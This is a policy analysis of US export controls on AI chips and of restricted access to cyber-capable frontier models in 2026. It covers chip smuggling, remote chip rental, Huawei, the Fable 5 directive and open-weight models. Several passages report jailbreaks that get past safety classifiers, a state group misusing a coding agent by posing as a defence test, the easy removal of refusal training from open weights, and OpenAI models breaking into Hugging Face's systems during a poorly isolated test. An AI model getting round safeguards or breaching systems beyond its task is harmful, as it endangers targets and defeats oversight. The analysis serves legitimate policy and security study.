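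Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, shows how hard it is to prove chip smuggling. According to The Tech Portal, it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, or about 120,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 for each chip and its share of a server. A genuine data-centre business needs chips on that scale, so no one can tell from the size of an order whether some of them will later be moved elsewhere. Megaspeed denies diverting any to China.

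Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have gone on elsewhere. Malaysia is conducting its own inquiry into re-exports. If any servers left Malaysia, each country could see only part of the route, and the United States depended on both for information.

According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported by ETV Bharat, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. But in November 2026 Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List. A listing would have restricted every supplier of American chips, not just Nvidia.

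Disagreement within the American government contributed to the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during the controversy over Megaspeed, and the new rule came out within days. BIS (2026) described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the Commerce Department normally writes such rules.

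The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers how well each country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports every month, so BIS gives up the ability to deny a licence in these cases but learns where the chips are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the parties and their ultimate owners, the destination, the product and the quantity.

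A licence helps only if the chips stay where the application said they would be. Congress is considering bills that would require American chips to confirm their location, and one method measures how quickly a chip responds to a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A faster response would prove that the chip was nearer. The American chip industry's trade association opposes the Chip Security Act because it considers such mechanisms untested and possibly infeasible (SIA, 2026). The government has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, which can expose a smuggling route but cannot monitor every chip.

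### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can rent the use of chips that never enter China. Since November 2023, American suppliers have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes older BIS advice that the export rules did not cover computing capacity, because the provider was not sending the customer any goods, software or technology.

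The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter chip controls, projected that rented capacity abroad would make up perhaps a quarter of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from a Nikkei Asia report. Even if the 2026 estimate is right, losing all the rented chips would leave Chinese developers with three-quarters of their capacity. The loss could hurt the leading developers more than that suggests, because the chips they rent are often better than those they can buy.

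The new rule is meant to control this trade through the chip seller. The seller needs a licence if it knows that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent have, or will have, access to more than 12 million TPP in total at a data centre anywhere outside the United States. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, 334 B200s or five large B200 racks would exceed the limit.

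BIS expects sellers to collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS will presume that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence if it passes the threshold. The rule covers intermediaries too, so if a company from another country uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese client, that use counts towards the threshold.

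A developer can still train an advanced model within the limit. DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. With 757 chips, one below the limit, the same training would take about five months. The rule counts together the chips in data centres that share work over a network, so a developer cannot easily split one large training run among several of them. Answering users' questions may be easier to spread over unconnected data centres, since each answer needs only a few chips.

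The rule also has deliberate gaps. Chips in American data centres have not been exported, so the rule does not apply to Chinese companies that rent them there. It exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, provided they do not generate text, images, audio, video or software. So an inspector who finds a Chinese company using a thousand chips would have to find out what they were being used for.

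BIS claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting, because chips in a data centre whose main user is Chinese are "for" a Chinese company. Data-centre operators have reason to object, because BIS had given contrary advice about cloud services and had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access. When BIS issued its guidance in May 2026, it also told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Morrison Foerster calls BIS's account of the older law contestable.

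Data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This penalty most deters companies that want to keep buying new chips. An operator satisfied with its current chips would lose less, though they would soon be outdated. The rule also raises the possibility of import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

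Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule arrived, according to a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. The first results may therefore reflect how BIS treats any contracts signed by then more than how well it can prevent new ones.

### Chinese chips

China's largest early supply of Huawei's AI chips depended heavily on a foreign manufacturer, TSMC. It made the processors for a Chinese customer without knowing that the customer was acting for Huawei. American officials told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors, enough for about a million of Huawei's 910C chips, which contain two each. The case showed that a company could comply with the wording of the rules on finished chips and still supply a banned buyer with their most important part.

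After the discovery, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories and packaging companies to presume that a processor from an advanced production line is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or its designer has official approval. The November rule removed some of the ways to overcome the presumption. It may also disrupt legitimate firms. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israeli designers, who cannot use one of the two routes to approval.

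Without TSMC, Huawei depends mainly on SMIC. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Private estimates were several times higher, partly because they included chips assembled from TSMC's processors. If all 200,000 were 910Cs, they would have the same combined TPP as about 158,000 H200s. By this measure, Kessler's figure for Huawei's 2025 output was in the same range as the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024.

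Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of its 910C chips and has more raw computing power than a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s, but it uses roughly four times the electricity. China can build power stations, so electricity is a smaller obstacle than the supply of chips.

The Ascend 950 will not by itself close the gap. Huawei has announced a speed of one quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives the chip a TPP of about 8,000. That is lower than the 910C's and about a seventh of the TPP of Nvidia's B300. But the 950 supports a number format for AI training that the 910C lacks, and Huawei says it has developed its own memory for the chip, which could reduce its dependence on foreign HBM.

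Chris McGuire, a former American official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei's output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and about 2% in 2027. He forecasts that Huawei's output will rise, but more slowly than Nvidia's. McGuire supports the controls, and his forecast depends on uncertain assumptions about how many usable chips SMIC can produce. Still, Huawei would need to produce many times more than he expects to match Nvidia soon.

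Software is another obstacle. Most large Chinese developers still train their models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to Huawei means rewriting and retesting much of their code. According to Singh, DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s, with a target of 2027. If it succeeds, other developers will be able to learn from its work.

Washington has also tried to stop Huawei from becoming a second supplier for other countries. In May 2025, it issued guidance warning that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascends, risks violating American law (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). This warning may deter companies that need American technology, but it has much less effect on Chinese companies that have already lost access to it.

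### The Dutch and Japanese partners

The controls on chipmaking equipment depend on a few suppliers acting together. American firms make many of the machines that etch and coat silicon, and ASML leads in lithography. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms, and Nikon competes with ASML. When the United States acted alone in October 2022, its own manufacturers had to give up Chinese customers while some of their foreign rivals continued to sell.

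The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment controls in early 2023. Japan's controls took effect that July and the main Dutch controls in September. In October the United States added equipment to its own list, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences* interprets as an attempt to match its partners. For most of a year, Chinese factories could order machines before the new restrictions took effect. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. Some of that increase came from ordinary demand for less advanced chips, and some from buyers who feared they would soon be unable to buy the machines.

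When the United States expanded its foreign direct product rules in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments had adopted similar controls. The exemption rewarded cooperation and avoided a quarrel like the one over the Siberian pipeline under CoCom. It also left the two governments free to set narrower controls than Washington wanted.

Maintenance is still in dispute. ASML's machines need spare parts and trained engineers, so refusing to service them could reduce China's production long after the sale. ASML and the Dutch government would lose income and might face Chinese retaliation, while the United States would receive much of the security benefit. Some members of Congress now want to force the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. That could close gaps in the short run but would also encourage foreign manufacturers to remove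 American parts so that Washington has less power over them.

### Do the controls buy time or pay for a rival?

Supporters believe the controls keep Chinese developers short of computing power and give the United States a longer lead. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said when the November rule came out that it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese developers' efforts to smuggle and rent foreign chips support the claim that the controls limit their computing power, because they would have little reason to do either if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

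Critics reply that customers who are refused American chips buy from Huawei instead and so help finance it. In Pak's *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, the Hong Kong economist Haishi Li accepts that the new rule on remote access will slow Chinese AI companies but calls it "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, who now have the home market to themselves. Nvidia lobbied against the rule, arguing that such limits would backfire on the United States. SIA (2024) adds that American chip companies make more than 80% of their sales abroad and need that income for research.

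The argument about research is weak in Nvidia's case so far. Its annual revenue rose from about $27 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to about $216 billion three years later, despite its losses in China. Equipment makers and smaller chip companies may be more exposed. Huawei's gain is harder to dismiss, because each sale gives it money, experience and users who help improve its software.

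The two sides are partly talking about different periods, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how they could both be right. Suppose Chinese factories supply 10 units of computing power this year, and China can import 40 more each year under free trade but only 10 under controls. If home production grows by 40% a year under free trade and by 80% under controls, controls leave China with less computing power in each of the first three years and more from the fourth. Its accumulated total is higher under controls from the sixth year. If controls raise the growth rate only to 50%, annual supply under controls isn't higher until the seventh year, or later if imports under free trade would also have grown. Whether controls reduce China's computing power in the long run therefore depends on how much they speed up Chinese production.

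China's recent conduct suggests that American refusals to sell chips have less effect than the critics claim. Beijing set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, years before the first chip rule. When Washington offered the H20 and later the H200, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying as many as they wanted. A government determined to build its own industry may protect it from imports whether or not the United States restricts exports. But officials may have felt able to discourage these purchases only because four years of controls had given Chinese suppliers time to improve and had persuaded officials that Nvidia was unreliable.

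The most useful evidence would show what limits Chinese production. If SMIC lacks equipment or CXMT cannot make enough memory, extra customers will mostly raise prices and lengthen queues, and the controls on equipment will matter more than the ban on selling chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant Pak interviewed, says Chinese chipmakers have been unable to keep up with demand, which fits this explanation. He thinks this could change from 2027, after four years of work on alternatives to the tools the United States cut off. If factories then expand roughly in line with Huawei's orders, the critics' argument becomes stronger.

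Figures for usable chips per silicon wafer, memory output and the price of Huawei's Ascend chips would therefore be more informative than announcements of new models. Sales abroad would also matter, because Huawei can win customers in a protected Chinese market with an inferior chip. If data centres in Southeast Asia or the Gulf choose Ascends when they could have had Nvidia's chips, foreign availability will have become a serious problem for the United States.

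A shortage of chips does not automatically produce a useful delay, so the supporters' case needs different evidence, showing how much computing power Chinese developers actually use compared with American ones and how long they take to reach the same capabilities. The cut-off for rented chips in February 2027 may offer a limited test. If BIS refuses most of the licences and Chinese developers postpone large training runs, rented computing was hard to replace. If their plans hardly change, they either have more chips at home than estimated or have found another way to get them.

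## Restricted access to the strongest closed models in 2026

Chip controls are meant to stop rivals from building strong AI models, but they don't stop a foreign hacker from renting an American one. By 2026 the strongest models could find and exploit software flaws. Their developers began to decide who should have that ability, and in June the US government overruled one of them.

### What a developer can do after the sale

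Users of a closed model never receive its weights, so the developer can decide with each request whether to serve them, but it has to know who they are. When Anthropic had to exclude foreigners in June 2026, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also sells access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so checking every user would probably need those companies' help. Vetting a small number of organisations is much easier.

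A developer can also give different users different versions of a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of organisations it trusted to work on defence. This separation works only while public users cannot get round Fable 5's safeguards.

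Anthropic blocks dangerous requests largely with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release, so more people with innocent requests got refusals. Some jailbreaks, or techniques for getting past the safeguards, unlock only a harmless task inside the margin, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but the company thinks somebody probably will.

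Some misuse will get through, so the developer also has to monitor users, for which it needs records. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, and admits that this hurt it commercially. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations by presenting the work as a test of defences. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign that September, but the group still broke into a few of its targets.

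Finally, the developer can withdraw the service within hours, provided nobody has stolen the weights. But users may keep a list of software flaws, or they may have collected enough answers to train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

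Restrictions on customers do not cover what developers do with their own models. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI wrongly believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski object to reports that the models had "gone rogue", because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

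### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released its first restricted model of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. The company reported that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser on its own. Anthropic limited access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes the programme's purpose as "to secure the world's most critical software". A general release would have given attackers and defenders the model's abilities on the same day. In June, Anthropic began selling the public Fable 5, a model of the same class without the dangerous abilities.

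OpenAI made a similar division in September with GPT-6 Astra. It grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest cybersecurity grade is "Critical". In the framework's April 2025 edition, a model reached that grade if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule this out for Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

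Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

Withholding an entire model, as Anthropic did in April, is safer than withholding only its cyber functions, because people cannot jailbreak a model they cannot access. But it also denies them the model's other functions and costs the developer most of its income from that model. A developer that withholds only the cyber functions can sell the rest, but security then depends on the classifiers. Competition favours the partial restriction, since a company that withholds its best model for months may lose customers to a rival with one nearly as good.

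### The directive of 12 June

In an executive order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the order did not authorise compulsory licensing, according to Compliance Week.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed a licence requirement anyway. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

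The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS can use to tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the two legal grounds that Lutnick gave:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
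- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could be diverted to foreign military intelligence, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet the order applied the same restrictions to a Canadian accountant as to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown considers the fear reasonable, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreign person in the world on these grounds.

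It is also doubtful that letting someone use a hosted model counts as an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use alone did not, and the same reading of the law let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that a user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or code. The regulations also allow a company to give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though an engineer could reconstruct the source code from it with enough work. This weakens the argument that access is an export because it makes distillation possible.

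The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another route, under which a model's answer might be controlled technology if someone needs the information in it to make a controlled item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he called the government's authority plausible but the facts murky. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on whether it had the authority to impose them.

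### What Amazon found, and how the models returned

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic's defence was essentially a claim of foreign availability. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could also write the exploit. If that is right, a Chinese spy could have got everything in Amazon's report from other models, despite the block on Fable 5. But Anthropic had an interest in this result, and officials may have worried less about that exploit than about what else the same method could unlock. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities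 unique to Mythos.

Four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government had published no criteria when the directive took effect.

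The restricted version returned before the public one. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The approved users were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. The restricted version had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it.

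The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted routine programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It continued to consult officials about which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, should get Mythos 5.

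The government thus gained information and some influence over future releases, although the formal controls lasted only 18 days. A less drastic measure might have achieved the same. The eventual fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic could perhaps have developed while Fable 5 stayed online. Rasser (2026) complains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted process for evaluating such risks and no proportionate remedies.

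The directive covered only one supplier, so an American or European who lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected to making such a process "the long-term default". Both suppliers are American, which makes coordination far easier than it was for the nuclear exporters.

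### Allies look for another supplier

Businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, and allied governments lost a tool for defending their networks. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Security professionals protested that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to IAPP, an association of privacy specialists.

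Woodward and Rogoyski argue that such acts drive other states towards alternative suppliers. Their main parallel is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. China built BeiDou, Russia revived its own system, and Europe, though a close US ally, built Galileo to protect itself against being cut off. Together they spent tens of billions of dollars.

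The parallel with military navigation systems is imperfect, partly because China and Russia would have wanted their own however the United States had behaved. A country that wants its own frontier model also faces a cost that, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a five-year project would have to match spending at least 32 times today's. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

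Switching to an existing model is much easier than building one. CEPA reported that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers and that Chinese open-weight models were a cheaper option. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* noted that an inferior foreign alternative may still be better than nothing. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expected countries that feared losing American models to turn to Chinese ones.

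These were mostly predictions, and signed contracts would be better evidence that customers are leaving than statements made during the outage. Many buyers may decide that a better model is worth the risk of another 18-day interruption. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, denies that the directive was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and thinks it may have reflected a real security concern, but the motive makes little difference to a customer who needs the service every day.

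### China's draft controls

China may not be a more dependable supplier. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, July 2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign use of their most advanced models. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened Beijing's wish to protect its own.

According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft that China's commerce ministry published on 16 October would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of restricted exports, but it would not cover access through websites, apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. Under the draft, a foreign company could still send requests to a model hosted in China.

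The draft instead restricts the transfer of the model itself. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft covers weights and source code for models trained on "important data", roughly data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A covered model must also have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Deploying such a model abroad would count as an export, though licensing might be automatic if the Chinese provider owns the computers. Z.ai, which offers models through Amazon's cloud, might therefore need permission to offer its largest ones there.

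The ministry's stated reason resembles Washington's. Its spokesperson warned that hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain and promises easier licensing for open-source work.

The draft would disrupt foreign users less than the American directive, since nobody would lose a hosted service. But it would keep more of them dependent on computers under Chinese control, and Beijing could still cut off their access later. Switching from an American service to a Chinese one gives that power to Beijing instead of Washington.

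### How long the first supplier's lead lasted

Restricting a model protects people only until someone else offers the same abilities more freely. A simulation from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives some idea of how quickly competitors catch up. In it, a model tries to get through an imitation corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

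In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed a simulated attack of this kind, though the best had managed a little over half. In April Mythos Preview became the first to finish all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and by May GPT-5.5 had matched that score. On this measure Anthropic's lead over its nearest closed rival lasted about a month. By late July the strongest closed models were succeeding in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts, and Kimi K3, whose developer was about to publish its weights, had succeeded in 1 of 10.

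The one-month gap is a rough figure because it measures the time between two test results, and either company may have had the ability for some time before the institute tested its model. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the two models may not have been equally good. Both can finish the test, so it is also weak evidence of how they compare on harder work. In June Anthropic still claimed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

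In the July comparison, the testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to find their maximum ability, so the test did not measure what a customer could do. The simulated network was also weakly defended. The National Cyber Security Centre noted that current models' attacks tend to be fairly easy to detect, so a company with alert staff would be a harder target.

### What a month is worth to defenders

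Defenders can use a head start to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. In July 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Suppose a Glasswing partner reports a flaw on the first day of the lead, the software's maker takes a month to release a fix, and half the remaining users install it in each month after that. If attackers catch up after one month, every user is still exposed. If they take three months, a quarter of users are exposed, and if they take six, about 3% are. These numbers are invented, but some delay of this kind is unavoidable, so the first month of a lead protects far fewer people than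 the months that follow.

The benefit is also uneven. A large software company can repair its own products as soon as it finds a flaw, but a small hospital with old equipment may not install a fix for years, if one exists. Woodward and Rogoyski make the same point about countries whose defenders cannot get the best models. The June directive cut off approved American users from Mythos 5 for two weeks, half as long as Anthropic's April lead had lasted, and cut off foreign partners for longer.

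GPT-5.5's arrival did not necessarily end the protection, because OpenAI had its own safeguards. If both suppliers keep dangerous functions from the public, an attacker still has to deceive one of them, and that supplier can close his account. He escapes this control once he can run a model with similar abilities himself. By this measure, defenders had more than three months rather than one, from Mythos Preview's first success in April to the planned release of Kimi K3's weights in late July.

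## Open-weight models: what can be controlled once rivals publish

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind Kimi K3, released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model on machines Moonshot cannot access, so Moonshot has much less control over it than Anthropic and OpenAI have over their closed models.

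### What a developer gives up by publishing

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what a developer permanently gives up by releasing a model's weights. The developer can no longer watch for misuse, improve safeguards as people find ways round them, choose who uses the model or withdraw it. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer would first have to find out who was breaking it.

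The safeguards that developers train into a model do go out with the weights, but they are fragile. Training adjusts the weights until the model tends to decline dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. The model keeps the underlying ability, so removing the refusals takes far less work than building the model did. UK AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" and found that safeguards hardly hindered its own tests of recent open-weight models.

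A developer could try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, for example by leaving certain material out of its training data. This is hard for hacking, because programmers use models to repair security flaws, which takes much of the same skill as exploiting them.

The features that make open weights risky also make them useful. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, a company can adapt it to its own work, and no provider can change it or take it away. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 had some reason to value a model that a provider can't withdraw.

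An authority that wants to stop a dangerous release therefore has to act beforehand. It can restrict the chips that developers train on, try to stop them from copying stronger models, or compete for their researchers. Researchers are difficult to control because they can change employers and they publish many of their methods. A developer can also choose to delay a release. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Z.ai, another Chinese company, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. But a single less cautious developer can undo this restraint by publishing a comparable model, which is the problem behind the unilateralist's curse.

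The US government has little formal say over the release of open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently does not cover open ones. The Chinese government is better placed to control releases because the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese companies. Its draft export rules of October 2026 would restrict the weights of some very large models but would also ease licensing for open-source work.

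### How far open-weight models lag

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it identified the leading open-weight model on an index that combines many benchmarks, then counted back to the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

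That test favors the open-weight model, which counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings. If its central estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the gap by a factor of almost two. It adds that some of this difference may not be real, since researchers often test Chinese models through outside hosts that may run them badly.

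UK AISI measured only cyber ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

| Measure | Open-weight models tested | Lag |
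|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | The best available, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

It is hard to say whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and the gap on its tests has since narrowed. Epoch's estimate of the general lag has grown slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The October cyber figure is higher than UK AISI's, but it comes from different tests, so it cannot show that the gap widened again over the summer.

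A lag measured in months is also weak evidence of how quickly open-weight models will match the next jump. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability that the institute had recorded. The institute cautioned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match those advances as quickly.

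### The British-American test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to give some indication of what can be controlled once rivals publish. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before the planned release of its weights. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is UK AISI's American counterpart.

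ExploitBench gives models 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far each model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the most serious stage, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

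Kimi K3 did better on the 32-step network attack. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

These samples are small, so one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and zero in 41 is compatible with a rate of up to about 9%. Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests the institutes could run, so the model's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

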